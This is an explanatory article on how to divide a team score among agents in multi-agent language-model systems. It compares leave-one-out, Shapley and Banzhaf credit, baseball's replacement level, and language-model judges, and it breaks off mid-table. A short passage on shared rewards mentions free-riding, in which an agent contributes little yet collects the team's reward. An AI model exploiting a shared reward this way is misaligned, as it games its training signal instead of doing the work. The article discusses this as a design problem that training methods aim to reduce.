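# Assigning credit to individual agents in a multi-agent AI system from team outcomes

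## The problem: one score, several contributors

Credit assignment is working out how much each part of a system contributed to the system's overall result. It is an old problem in machine learning, where a program that plays a game may learn only at the end whether it won. It also arises, more recently, in multi-agent AI systems, in which several language models, or several copies of one model, divide a task, use tools such as web search or a test runner, and hand work to one another. The people who run such a system often have a single score for the joint product but want to know what each agent contributed.

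A small software team might have three agents. A planner reads a programming task and writes a plan. A coder turns the plan into a program. A reviewer reads the program and its results on a few public tests, then either accepts it or sends it back with comments. The final program then passes or fails a set of hidden tests that none of the agents ever sees. One such attempt at one task is a run, and its result, 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, is the team outcome. Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) built almost exactly this team in *Agents with Feelings?*. They allowed three rounds of revision, after which the latest version went to the hidden tests even if the reviewer had not accepted it.

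### Why one outcome fits many divisions of credit

Suppose the program passes. Credit is the part of that outcome ascribed to one agent, and if the credits have to add up to the outcome, then

credit(planner) + credit(coder) + credit(reviewer) = 1.

If the credits of three agents must add up to the team's score of 1, there is one equation with three unknowns. Equal thirds satisfy it, as does 1 for the coder and 0 for the others. So does 0.6, 0.7 and −0.3, where the negative credit would fit a reviewer whose comments made the program worse, but not bad enough to fail. More runs with the same three agents do not help much. If they pass 70 tasks out of 100, the credits must add up to 0.7, but there is still only one equation. The Shapley value, which is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which the team could be assembled, gives a single division, but calculating it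 requires scores from partial teams, which runs of the full team do not provide.

Besides the score, there is the trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and routing decisions. A careful reader can often, but not always, tell from it who found the bug. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a short proof that a text log can leave open even whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose the software team's reviewer sends the draft back in half of all runs, for a reason the log does not record, and every run passes. One possibility is that the returned drafts had a fault that would have made them fail, while the accepted drafts would have passed with or without revision. Then a reviewer that always sent drafts back would pass every task, and one that never did would pass half. Another possibility is that the returned drafts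 were already fine, and revision would have broken the accepted ones. Then always sending drafts back would pass half the tasks, and never doing so would pass all of them. The logs are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires an intervention or an assumption about the missing reason.

### Which step, and who

The question "what earned the pass?" combines two problems. The first, temporal credit assignment, is to determine which steps contributed to the result. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) illustrates it with chess, where the player receives +1, 0 or −1 only at the end of the game, though the final move is certainly not the whole cause of a win. The second is to determine how much each member contributed, which Agogino and Tumer call structural credit assignment in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*. Their example is robot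 soccer, where a learning algorithm has to determine one player's part in the team's win.

Agogino and Tumer also showed that the first problem can be turned into the second. They assign a separate decision-maker to each situation a single learner can meet, and each one chooses its move in advance, so the sequence of steps becomes a team. Some of the mathematics therefore applies to both problems. It is still useful in practice to keep them separate, because they call for different changes. If a coder writes a bad first draft and a good second one, for example, the combined score for both steps is a poor guide to the quality of either.

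*Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) scores roles and rounds separately in a system where a planner, a solver and a critic work in rounds. A language model grades each role's message in each round, once on its own and once for its contribution to the group's reasoning. The role's credit is a weighted mix of the two grades, averaged over the rounds. The summary that closes each round gets a separate grade. Li and colleagues warn that the last round or the last speaker is not necessarily responsible for a final success, since an earlier round may have been decisive or harmful. However, their grades are judgments of quality, and they did not test whether changing a message would change the outcome.

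### Agent, role, model and tool

"Who" can also refer to a role, a model, an agent or a tool. A role is a job in the team, such as planner or reviewer, whichever model does it. A model is the trained network. An agent is a model working in a given role with given instructions and tools. A tool is something an agent calls, such as the program that runs the public tests. If that program wrongly reports a pass, the reviewer's approval may have been sensible.

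Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents that Matter* that an agent's contribution depends on the model's capability, the agent's role and its interactions with other agents. One of their experiments swaps the model under an agent while keeping the role, prompt and tools the same. This measures the effect of the swap but provides little evidence about whether the team needs a given role, such as a reviewer, at all. Instructions have a separate effect, which should not be credited to the model. Ding and colleagues gave their agents descriptions of a personality and a mood, such as cautious or impatient. For a given model, the share of programs that passed differed by 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points between the best and worst descriptions, though some of that gap is luck because the comparison picks the extremes out of 54 descriptions.

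A reward or credit can also attach to finer or coarser units. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a second survey by the same author, lists eight possible units: team, orchestrator, role, agent, turn, message, tool call and token. The orchestrator is the agent that splits the task, creates or calls other agents and combines their results. A token is the word fragment that a language model produces at each step. Of the 84 works Zhang collected, 23 assigned the reward or credit to the agent and only two to the message.

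### Reward, baseline and advantage

Much of the work on credit comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, and its terms are common throughout that work. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing its next action based on what it has seen so far. A reward is the number that training is meant to increase. Under a shared reward, every agent gets the same number. For example, the planner, coder and reviewer each receive 1 when the program passes.

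A pass on an easy task is no news, so trainers subtract a baseline, the score they would have expected anyway. What remains is the advantage, which for an action *a* in a situation *s* is

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V is the expected final reward from that situation and Q is the expected final reward once the agent has taken the action. Group relative policy optimization, a widely used training method, estimates the baseline by running the same task several times and taking the mean. Say the software team tries a task four times and passes once. The mean is 0.25, the passing run has an advantage of 0.75, and each failing run has −0.25.

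The basic method then assigns that one number to every token in the run. The baseline corrects for the difficulty of the task, but it does not separate the planner's contribution from the reviewer's, or a good step from a bad one. In his survey of credit assignment, Zhang cites a setup in which agents working on real software bugs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If such an attempt fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, dozens of correct later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

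Agogino and Tumer identify a benefit of a shared reward: no agent can raise its own reward by an action that lowers the team's. But the reward is noisy, because it also depends on what every other agent did. The larger the team, the harder it is for an agent to pick out the effect of its own actions. A shared reward also allows free-riding, in which an agent contributes little and collects the same reward as the rest. Training methods that give each agent its own advantage try to reduce the noise without rewarding agents for actions that hurt the team.

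### Four uses of credit

The best way to assign credit depends on what the credit will be used for. Suppose the task requires the program to handle an empty list. The planner omits this requirement, the coder follows the plan, the reviewer accepts the code, and the program fails a hidden test with an empty list.

Any of several changes would have made this run pass: a line in the plan, a coder that reads the original task, or a reviewer that tries empty inputs. Choosing one of these as the fault requires a rule. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures to agents, assigns blame to the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a later verifier was responsible for catching the mistake, that step is the verifier's. By this rule, the reviewer is at fault. If the reviewer's instructions didn't include checking against the task, the blame would move to an earlier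 agent, even with the same messages in the trace.

Deciding which agent to replace requires comparing its average performance over many tasks with that of a specific alternative. One forgotten requirement hardly matters if the planner is otherwise better than any available substitute. The answer also becomes outdated as models change. Anthropic reports that, in a system where a planner, a generator and an evaluator built software, the evaluator caught meaningful problems throughout when the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After the move to Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary overhead on tasks the generator now handled reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. This is an engineer's account of a handful of builds, not a controlled comparison, but it makes assigning the evaluator a fixed value hard to justify.

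Training needs a number for each action, over thousands of runs. Individual numbers can be far off as long as their errors cancel, but the agents learn any systematic error. In the failed run, training should make the planner's omission less likely without affecting the coder's faithful work, but a shared reward penalises both.

Accountability involves people and their duties as well as agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines attribution as assigning causal responsibility to the agents whose actions produced an outcome and to their principals, for whom they act. It adds that some outcomes have no single point of failure. The first obstacle is often incomplete records. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), the log shows that one agent called an outside service and received sensitive data, but not that another agent had started the task. Divided authority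 is another obstacle. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrator that is nominally in charge but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while the sub-agents control the action but lack the wider context. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) offers company law as a model, since it holds the firm liable instead of the individual employee. Under that model, a customer whose empty list crashed the program doesn't need to know how much the planner, coder and reviewer each contributed, but the firm that deployed them does if it wants to prevent another crash.

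### What sport has in common with AI teams

Sports analysts have worked on a similar problem for a long time. *Presenting Multiagent Challenges in Team Sports Analytics* (Radke and Orchard, 2023) draws the comparison for ice hockey, basketball and soccer. Players hold positions with individual tasks but win or lose together. Their abilities often depend directly on their teammates, so analysts have to judge a player in the context of the team, the opponents and the state of the game. Players are paid according to their performance, and their own incentives can conflict with the team's strategy. Analysts can estimate individual contributions only because line-ups change, in hockey about once a minute. Adjusted plus-minus relies on these changes to estimate each player's contribution by regressing team scores on who took part.

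A hockey analyst has to work with the line-ups the coach chose, in matches that nobody can replay. With AI teams, the experimenter can run the same task again, copy an agent, remove one, or reset it to a clean start. Lu and colleagues tested every possible line-up of small teams, 31 for a team of five, and ran each one three times. However, removing an orchestrator may stop the system from working at all, and a repeat is seldom exact. Zhang points out in the credit-assignment survey that feeding the same text back to a model does not necessarily restore its internal state, and it does not restore the websites or files the agents were working on.

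One model can also fill every role, as in the main experiments of Lu and colleagues. Unlike a goalkeeper and a striker, the planner and the reviewer may be the same network with different instructions, so retraining it on the planner's mistakes also changes the reviewer. Team size can also vary more than in sport. *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems* (2025) lists a fixed set of agents among the usual assumptions of credit methods, which holds for basketball, with five players a side. But according to Zhang's survey of orchestration traces, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 can work with up to 300 sub-agents, and the orchestrator decides during the run how many to create.

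### The order of work

The first step is to define credit by specifying which agent or message is being assessed, what it is compared with, and which score is used. The choice of score can reverse the answer. In a medical team that Lu and colleagues audited, agents that improved diagnostic accuracy could lower the score for ethical behaviour. The definition also determines which runs to collect. For example, measuring the effect of replacing the coder's model requires runs with the replacement in place, however many ordinary runs are available. The next steps are to estimate credit and check the estimates on tasks that weren't used to produce them. Lu and colleagues used 100 tasks per benchmark to estimate credit and a separate 200 to test the effect of intervening on the top-ranked agents. Using the estimates to rewrite a prompt, replace a model or assign a reward can be justified only after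 this check. Each of these actions changes the team, so the old estimates then describe only the earlier version.

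## Choosing what an agent is compared with

An agent's credit is the difference between two team scores, one with the agent as it is and one with something else in its place. The alternative might be nothing at all, a different model, the same model with better instructions, or a cheap standard agent. These comparisons give different numbers and often rank the agents differently, so a credit score means little until the reader knows what the alternative was. Lu and colleagues built their study around this choice. Their simplest measure is

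credit = v(team with the agent changed) − v(team unchanged),

where v is the expected score over many tasks, and the change can be a removal, a new model or a new prompt.

Leave-one-out credit is usually the full team's score minus the score without the agent, so a useful agent gets a positive number. Lu and colleagues subtract in the opposite order. If a team passes 70% of its tasks with the coder and 50% without it, the coder's credit would usually be +0.20, but in their paper it is −0.20. A high removal score there means that removing the agent helps, and the "top-ranked" agent is the first one to drop. The figures from their study below use their sign convention.

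Lu and colleagues ran teams of GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks. PlanCraft has crafting tasks from the game Minecraft. WorkBench consists of office requests, handled with 26 tools for calendars, email, customer records and the like. BrowseComp-Plus has hard research questions about a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and LiveCodeBench has competitive programming problems with hidden tests. Each team had four or five workers with separate roles. Workers in independent teams worked alone, while those in decentralized teams shared findings as peers. Centralized teams had an orchestrator that instructed the workers, and hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and sharing between peers. To test whether their agent rankings were useful, Lu and colleagues changed the top-ranked agent, then the top two, and so on, on the 200 tasks they had kept for testing.

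### Removing the agent

Removing an agent shows whether the team needs it. Removal lowered the success rate, averaged over all possible line-ups, for 91% of the combinations of agent, benchmark and structure. The largest drops, 0.62 and 0.64, came from removing the LiveCodeBench coder in the two structures without an orchestrator. The coder is the only agent with the tool for writing the program, and any agent with sole access to that tool would get credit for every task the team solved, even if its code were ordinary.

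Orchestrators have a similar advantage. In every centralized and hybrid team, the orchestrator had the most negative removal score, between −0.16 and −0.34. Some researchers give a score of zero to any line-up that cannot run because its orchestrator is missing, but Lu and colleagues point out that this mixes up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

*Agent That Matters*, an earlier workshop version of the study, found the same kind of dependence in MetaGPT, a system that imitates a software company. Its product manager agent was a veto player, meaning no line-up achieved anything without it. The quality assurance agent added almost nothing or made things worse.

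Removing an agent from a full team can therefore improve its results. On WorkBench, dropping the top-ranked agent raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut token use by 26.5%. Removal is harmful in most of the averages, but those include small teams, where fewer other agents can make up for the missing one. On the harder BrowseComp-Plus, even the first removal lowered the success rate.

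### Asking a model to imagine the removal

Re-running a team without each of its agents in turn is expensive. Lu and colleagues spent $4,165 to run every line-up once on BrowseComp-Plus across the four structures, compared with $22 to have a language model predict the same results.

Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection*, proposed a way to approximate the effect of removing an agent from a debate, in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. After the last round, they instruct the other agents to rethink the question while disregarding the agent being assessed. This takes one extra round, whereas actually removing the agent requires a whole new debate. With N agents and T rounds, the tokens needed to assess one agent grow in proportion to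 N instead of T × N².

Cui and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics, general knowledge and short biographies, with GPT-3.5 as the strong agent and Baichuan2-7B as the weak one. For strong agents, imagined and real removal moved the team's score in the same direction in six of nine set-ups, but the sizes of the changes could differ greatly. In a mathematics debate between one strong agent and three weak ones, the full team scored 56.8%. Removing the strong agent lowered the score to 32.0%, while telling the other agents to disregard it lowered the score only to 46.8%. The other agents had already read its answers, which probably explains much of the gap.

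Lu and colleagues used language models as outside judges. They gave each judge the task and every agent's transcript, marked the agents to ignore, and asked whether the rest would have succeeded. They then ran the reduced teams to check the predictions. On PlanCraft, the predictions were wrong in 30–52% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most of the errors were predictions of success for teams that failed.

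Stronger judges were no better, and GPT-5.4 overestimated the reduced teams more than the smaller GPT-5-mini did. Lu and colleagues also tried a detailed rubric, self-criticism and a majority vote over three judgments, but none reliably helped.

The judges were sometimes better at ranking line-ups than at predicting their scores. In centralized PlanCraft teams, their rankings correlated with the real rankings at 0.67 to 0.80, not far below the 0.76 to 0.86 at which repeated real runs correlated with each other. Yet their score estimates were much worse than guessing the average score every time. In hybrid teams, they failed at ranking too.

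The judges did well on LiveCodeBench when the agents worked independently, since a judge only had to notice that only the coder could write a program. Once the agents communicated, the judges gave teams without a coder much higher scores than they deserved. A plausible reason is that the other agents' transcripts then contained traces of the coder's work. A judge would have to disregard those traces and work out what the other agents would have done without the coder.

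*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the language model an easier task than predicting what would happen without an agent. The method traces the parts of the output that earned points back to the earlier statements behind them, and the model only has to identify each short link. The paper includes counterfactual checks of these judgments. However, a correct chain of links shows only how the team reached its answer this time, and the team might have reached it another way without the agent.

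Imagined removal may still be useful for a first look at many line-ups, with real runs to check the important ones. However, it may not save money, since it increased token use in *Agent That Matters*.

### Changing the model or the prompt

Swapping an agent's model for another, instead of removing the agent, keeps every role filled. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) used swaps to value the planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules of an agent. Lu and colleagues later applied them to whole teams, mainly substituting OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The effects were about half the size of those from removal, and 46% were positive.

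Swapping an orchestrator's model changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03. The teams needed an orchestrator, but it mattered little which of the two models filled that role. Credit, measured by Shapley values, was also spread more evenly under model swaps than under removal, on all four benchmarks and in both centralized and hybrid teams. Lu and colleagues measured this spread with normalized entropy, which is 0 if one agent has all the credit, positive or negative, and 1 if every agent's credit is the same size. For centralized PlanCraft teams, it was 0.58 under removal and 0.93 under model swaps.

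A swap score applies only to the two models being swapped. When Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes on PlanCraft, the rankings changed with the substitute, especially near the bottom. Model size did not reliably predict quality, as the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 performed similarly in most of the tests. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so swapping it in was much like removing the agent.

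Comparing an agent with a better-instructed version of itself measures its room for improvement. Lu and colleagues used an automatic optimizer and 100 further tasks to rewrite all the agents' prompts, then measured the effect of each new prompt. The LiveCodeBench coder's new prompt produced a gain of only 0.02 to 0.03, although removing the coder had a large effect.

Removal scores are therefore a weak guide to whose prompt to rewrite. Lu and colleagues compared CG-OPO, an existing method that chooses agents by their removal scores, with choosing agents by the measured effect of the new prompt. With one rewritten prompt per team, average success was 44.2% with CG-OPO and 48.0% with their method. On WorkBench, the gains were 4 and 11 points, respectively.

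Someone has to write all the new prompts before measuring them, but the measurement is still useful because using every new prompt isn't always best. On PlanCraft, using only three of the new prompts scored 2.7 points higher than using the full set and took 25% fewer tokens.

### Replacement level

Baseball analysts compare a player with a cheap, readily available substitute, called a replacement-level player. Wins above replacement (WAR) estimates how many more games a team won with the player than it would have won with that substitute. FanGraphs' *Unifying Replacement Level* quotes the analyst Tom Tango, who defines replacement level as the talent a team could get for the minimum salary or at minimal cost in a trade.

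*Tripod* (2020), an essay on baselines, uses an example to show why players should not be compared with nothing. A batter who makes 499 outs and draws one walk in 500 plate appearances has still contributed something. But the team could easily find someone far better for the minimum salary, so it has no reason to pay this player.

An average player is also an awkward standard, because regular players who are slightly below average look worse than substitutes who hardly play. FanGraphs' *Why Replacement Level?* compares two hitters from 2012. Zack Cozart was 8.1 runs below average over 600 plate appearances, and Danny Worth, a weaker hitter, was 2.9 below over 90. Comparing them with an average player wrongly ranks Worth as more valuable.

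Baseball-Reference's *WAR Explained* breaks the calculation into two parts:

runs above replacement = (player − average) + (average − replacement),

with all three measured in runs. About ten runs make one win. A team made up entirely of replacement-level players would win 29.4% of its games, or about 48 of 162. Of the 2,430 wins in a full season, the players therefore share only about 1,000 as credit. The other 1,430 are what thirty replacement-level teams would have won anyway.

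The exact replacement level is partly a convention. Before 2013, Baseball-Reference credited the pitcher Jack Morris with 39.3 career wins above replacement and FanGraphs credited him with 56.9, because they used different replacement levels. Both rated him slightly above average. The two sites then adopted a common level, which Baumer, Jensen and Matthews (2013) call ad hoc in *openWAR*. They instead count the 750 places on team rosters and treat everyone beyond the 750 most-used players as a replacement. Each player's baseline is then the average replacement's performance over the same amount of playing time.

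Doane (2026), in *Comparing wins above replacement across baseball history*, checked WAR totals by adding the players' WAR to the wins expected at replacement level for 1,471 team seasons. The sums differed from the teams' actual records by an average of 3.7 to 4.7 wins per 162 games, depending on the version of WAR. This supports the overall scale of WAR but not the share credited to each player, since opposite errors for two teammates would cancel out. A formula that used only the runs each team scored and allowed came closer to the actual records than any version of WAR.

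An orchestrator's credit also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a software team with an orchestrator passes 70% of its tasks. Without the orchestrator, nobody receives any work and the team passes none, so comparing the orchestrator with nothing gives it credit for all 70 points. If a short script handed each task from planner to coder to reviewer instead, the team might pass 65%, and the orchestrator would get credit for 5 points compared with the script.

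This example is invented, but results from the teams of Lu and colleagues suggest the same conclusion. On BrowseComp-Plus, the decentralized teams, which had no orchestrator, solved between 42% and 49% of the tasks, as did the centralized and hybrid teams. The software also has a fallback much like the script. If it can't read the orchestrator's plan, it gives each worker a generic subtask. This fallback would be a sensible alternative to compare with, but none of the study's four comparisons uses it.

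A replacement-level agent should be cheap and able to do the job, and all candidates for a role should be compared with the same one. The baseline also needs a date because it can change over time. *Tripod* describes a proposal to raise a player's baseline over the years, because a team eventually finds someone better than its first emergency substitute. New baseball teams took eight years on average to win half their games. The cheap AI agents available can improve much faster than that, so an agent's credit may fall even if the agent has not changed.

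### One change or every line-up

A comparison also depends on which teammates are present. Leave-one-out changes one agent at a time and keeps the rest of the full team, so it requires n + 1 line-ups for n agents. The Shapley value requires every possible line-up, and the number of line-ups doubles with each extra agent.

Lu and colleagues found that the two rankings had average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the type of change, though their appendix gives the lowest figure as 0.63. Leave-one-out used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. Part of the agreement came from indispensable agents, which both methods easily find. When Lu and colleagues kept those agents in every line-up, the correlation for the remaining agents fell by 0.11 on average.

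WorkBench had two identical agents for customer records and email. Leave-one-out gave both almost no credit because either could cover for the other. This redundancy lowered leave-one-out's correlation with Shapley values under removal to 0.50 in independent teams and 0.10 in decentralized ones.

Leave-one-out takes less computation than the Shapley method and was nearly as good for choosing which agents to change. Lu and colleagues changed agents in the order each method ranked them and averaged the success rate over the whole sequence, from no agents changed to all of them. The average was only 0.004 lower with the leave-one-out ranking than with the Shapley ranking, against a typical value of 0.38. This supports starting with leave-one-out when repairing a team, but it doesn't justify giving two interchangeable agents no credit.

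### Which score to use

Better diagnosis could come with worse ethics in MDTeamGPT, a simulated medical consultation in which one agent assigns the case, specialists discuss it, and reviewers check the outcome. Lu and colleagues replaced the agents' GPT-5-mini with Qwen 3.5, one agent at a time, and scored the team on 100 diagnostic questions and 200 medical ethics questions.

The two rankings were nearly opposite. Swapping the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, the largest gain. Swapping the safety reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 0.08 and accuracy by only 0.01, or one question in 100.

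Lu and colleagues then changed the models of the specialist, the triage agent and the reasoning reviewer together. The ethics score rose by 4 points with no loss of accuracy. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points. So an agent with a poor ethics score may need a different model, even though the team does worse without its role.

When a team has several goals, it is safer to calculate credit for each goal separately and then combine the results, because a single total could hide this kind of conflict. The table gives a suitable comparison for each use.

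| Use of the credit | Compare the agent with | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping an agent | The team without it, in real runs | A missing tool or orchestrator can stop the run |
| Changing an agent's model | The same agent on the proposed model | The result applies only to that pair of models |
| Choosing whose prompt to rewrite | The same agent with the new prompt | Removal scores often favour other agents |
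| Judging whether an agent is worth its price | A cheap standard agent in the same role | The standard improves over time |
| Screening many line-ups cheaply | A judge's prediction of the team without it | Real runs must confirm important results |
| Repairing one failed run | The same run with one message or action corrected | Average credit may not explain this failure |
| Training an agent | The result expected before it acted | Systematic errors become part of what it learns |
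| Assigning responsibility | What its role and instructions required | The records must show who started and approved each action |

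## Dividing a team's score by running partial teams

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value both use the scores of partial teams, which are teams with some agents missing. Let N be the full team and S any set of its agents. Then v(S) is the expected score when only the agents in S take part, averaged over many tasks and repeated runs. For pass-or-fail tasks, v(S) is the pass rate.

Measuring v(S) requires choosing what replaces the absent agents. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fixed baseline, such as an agent that does nothing or a frozen reference model. If absent agents do nothing, an empty team scores 0, and the credits can add up to the full team's score. If a reference model replaces each absent agent, a team made up only of stand-ins might pass 30% of the tasks, and the real agents' credits can add up only to the improvement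 over that 30%. Yang and colleagues write that the credits add up to the whole reward, but this is true only if a team of stand-ins scores 0.

Take the software team again, with invented pass rates and absent agents that do nothing.

| Partial team | v(S) |
|---|---|
| Coder | 0.40 |
| Planner and coder | 0.60 |
| Coder and reviewer | 0.50 |
| Planner, coder and reviewer | 0.65 |
| Any team without the coder | 0 |

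The leave-one-out credit of agent *i* is

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i).

The planner gets 0.65 − 0.50 = 0.15, the coder gets 0.65 − 0 = 0.65, and the reviewer gets 0.65 − 0.60 = 0.05. A positive number means the agent helps.

These credits add up to 0.85, although the team scored only 0.65. The planner's 0.15 comes from passes that also needed the coder, and the coder's 0.65 already includes them. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a team that scores 1 if everyone is present and 0 otherwise. Every member then has a leave-one-out credit of 1, so the credits in a team of five would add up to 5 for a score of 1.

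### Averaging over the order of joining

The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging what each agent adds when it joins the team, over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | Planner adds | Coder adds | Reviewer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, reviewer | 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Planner, reviewer, coder | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Coder, planner, reviewer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
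| Coder, reviewer, planner | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reviewer, planner, coder | 0 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Reviewer, coder, planner | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.083** | **0.533** | **0.033** |

Every row adds up to 0.65, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. For a team of n agents, the general formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other agents, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in S come before agent *i* in a random order.

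Lloyd Shapley introduced the axioms behind this formula in 1953, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) lists them in the now-common four-part form. Efficiency means that the credits add up to the full team's score. Symmetry means that two agents that add the same amount to every partial team get the same credit. The null-player axiom gives no credit to an agent that adds nothing to any partial team. Additivity means that if the score is the sum of two others, such as points for a program's correctness and points for its speed, an agent's credit for the total equals its credit for correctness plus its credit for speed. Additivity can't split the credit this way if the program must be both correct and fast to earn any points, because that score is not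 a sum.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, but other rules satisfy any three of them. Leave-one-out satisfies all but efficiency. Splitting the score into equal thirds satisfies all but the null-player axiom, since an idle agent would get a third. Splitting it equally among everyone except null players satisfies all but additivity. Using a single fixed order satisfies all but symmetry. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) illustrates this lack of symmetry with the product of three variables, where the last variable in the order gets all the credit and the other two get none.

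### Two agents that do the same job

Suppose the software team adds a second reviewer that catches exactly the same mistakes as the first. Removing either one doesn't change the pass rate, so both have a leave-one-out credit of zero. But removing both lowers the pass rate from 0.65 to 0.60, so an engineer who dropped both because of their zero credit would lose five percentage points.

The Shapley value gives each reviewer 0.0125, so together they get 0.025, less than the 0.033 the single reviewer had. A reviewer adds something only if it joins after the coder and before the other reviewer, and the first of two reviewers is more likely than a single one to join before the coder. The planner's credit also falls slightly, to 0.079, while the coder's rises to 0.546. If the team copies the coder instead, the two coders get 0.492 together, down from 0.533, and both the planner and the reviewer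 gain.

An owner can also gain credit by copying an agent. Suppose two search agents with different owners can each answer the same 60% of a set of questions. Together they still answer 60%, and the Shapley value gives each 0.30. If one owner adds a copy of their agent, the three interchangeable agents get 0.20 each, and that owner's total rises to 0.40 even though the team answers no more questions.

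Han and colleagues studied this manipulation for data markets, where a seller could offer the same data under several names. They proved that the Shapley value does not protect against it when returns diminish, meaning that an agent never adds more to a larger team than to a smaller team within it. An owner then never loses total credit by making a copy and may gain. The search agents meet this condition, but the software team doesn't, because the reviewer adds nothing alone and 0.10 once there is a coder.

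Under the Shapley value, symmetry guarantees an exact copy of an agent the same credit as the original. Yang and colleagues argue that the Shapley value discourages competition between agents, partly because duplicating another agent's work earns almost nothing, but that is true of leave-one-out instead.

One alternative is the Banzhaf value, which gives every partial team the same weight:

β(i) = Σ [ v(S with i) − v(S) ] / 2^(n−1).

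With this rule, the owner of the copied search agent gets 0.30 both before and after making the first copy, and further copies reduce the owner's total. The drawback is that Banzhaf values don't always add up to the team's score. Here the three search agents get 0.15 each, or 0.45 in total, but the team's score is 0.60.

### The cost of partial teams

A team of n agents has 2^n − 1 partial teams, counting the full team but not the empty one. That is 7 for three agents, 1,023 for ten and over a million for twenty. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (2026) notes that the expense comes from running these teams, not from the Shapley arithmetic. On the crafting tasks in PlanCraft, Lu and colleagues spent an average of $264 per team structure evaluating all the line-ups needed for Shapley values, compared with $57 for leave-one-out.

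Measuring small credits also takes many runs. If the full software team and the team without its reviewer each make 100 independent attempts, the difference between their pass rates has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the reviewer's leave-one-out credit of 0.05. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take about 4,700 attempts by each team. Giving both teams the same tasks usually reduces the error, since some tasks are hard for both. With 100 attempts per partial team, the reviewer's Shapley value has a smaller standard error, about 0.026, but the value itself is only 0.033.

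For larger teams, experimenters usually sample orders. They draw a random order, add the agents one at a time, record how much each one changes the score, and average each agent's changes over many orders. For twenty agents, 200 orders need at most 4,000 team evaluations instead of about a million. The same 200 orders might save little for ten agents, because there are only 1,023 partial teams.

Sampling weakens the guarantees. Two identical reviewers will usually get slightly different estimates, which breaks symmetry, and noisy runs can give an idle agent some credit. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, says the greatest unresolved issue in applying the method is that approximations can fail the axioms most authors use to justify it.

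*Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning* (2022) offers a weaker guarantee that estimates can meet. With a chosen probability, a null player's estimate must be within ε₂ of zero, and the estimates for two agents with the same true credit φ may differ by at most 2(ε₁|φ| + ε₂). The tolerances have to be small compared with the credits. With ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 0.01, the estimates for the two reviewers could differ by as much as 0.0225, which is more than the 0.0125 each deserves.

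When online basketball games assign teams at random, analysts see the same players in only a few combinations. In *MVP-Shapley*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) therefore divided credit among statistics instead of players. They trained a model on 31,627 NBA games to predict the winner from the players' statistics, then calculated each statistic's contribution to the prediction and added up the contributions for each player. The model was right 99% of the time, but its inputs came from the finished game and included each player's plus-minus (the team's points margin while that player was on court). The resulting credit explains a prediction about a game already played, rather than estimating what the team would have scored without the player.

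### Teams that cannot run in every combination

Many partial teams of AI agents can't do anything. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this in *HiveMind*, the source of the CG-OPO method, to reduce the number of runs needed for a stock-trading team. Three analysts studied the news, prices and company accounts, three more agents turned the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader made the decision. A team could trade only if it had the trader and at least one agent from each of the other two groups. That left 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 possible teams, counting the empty one, and Xia and colleagues gave the rest a value of zero without running them.

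The second shortcut was to reuse an agent's output whenever the agent would have received the same inputs in another team. Together, the two shortcuts reduced the number of model calls from 448 to 73 and gave the same credits as the full calculation in all the tests. Reusing outputs assumes that an agent always responds to the same inputs in the same way. If it doesn't, one lucky output can raise the scores of many teams.

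This method doesn't run useless teams but still counts them in the average. For example, the trader joins first in one-seventh of all orders and gets no credit in those orders. Other variants change the orders or the values, as in the software team example.

| Rule | Planner | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
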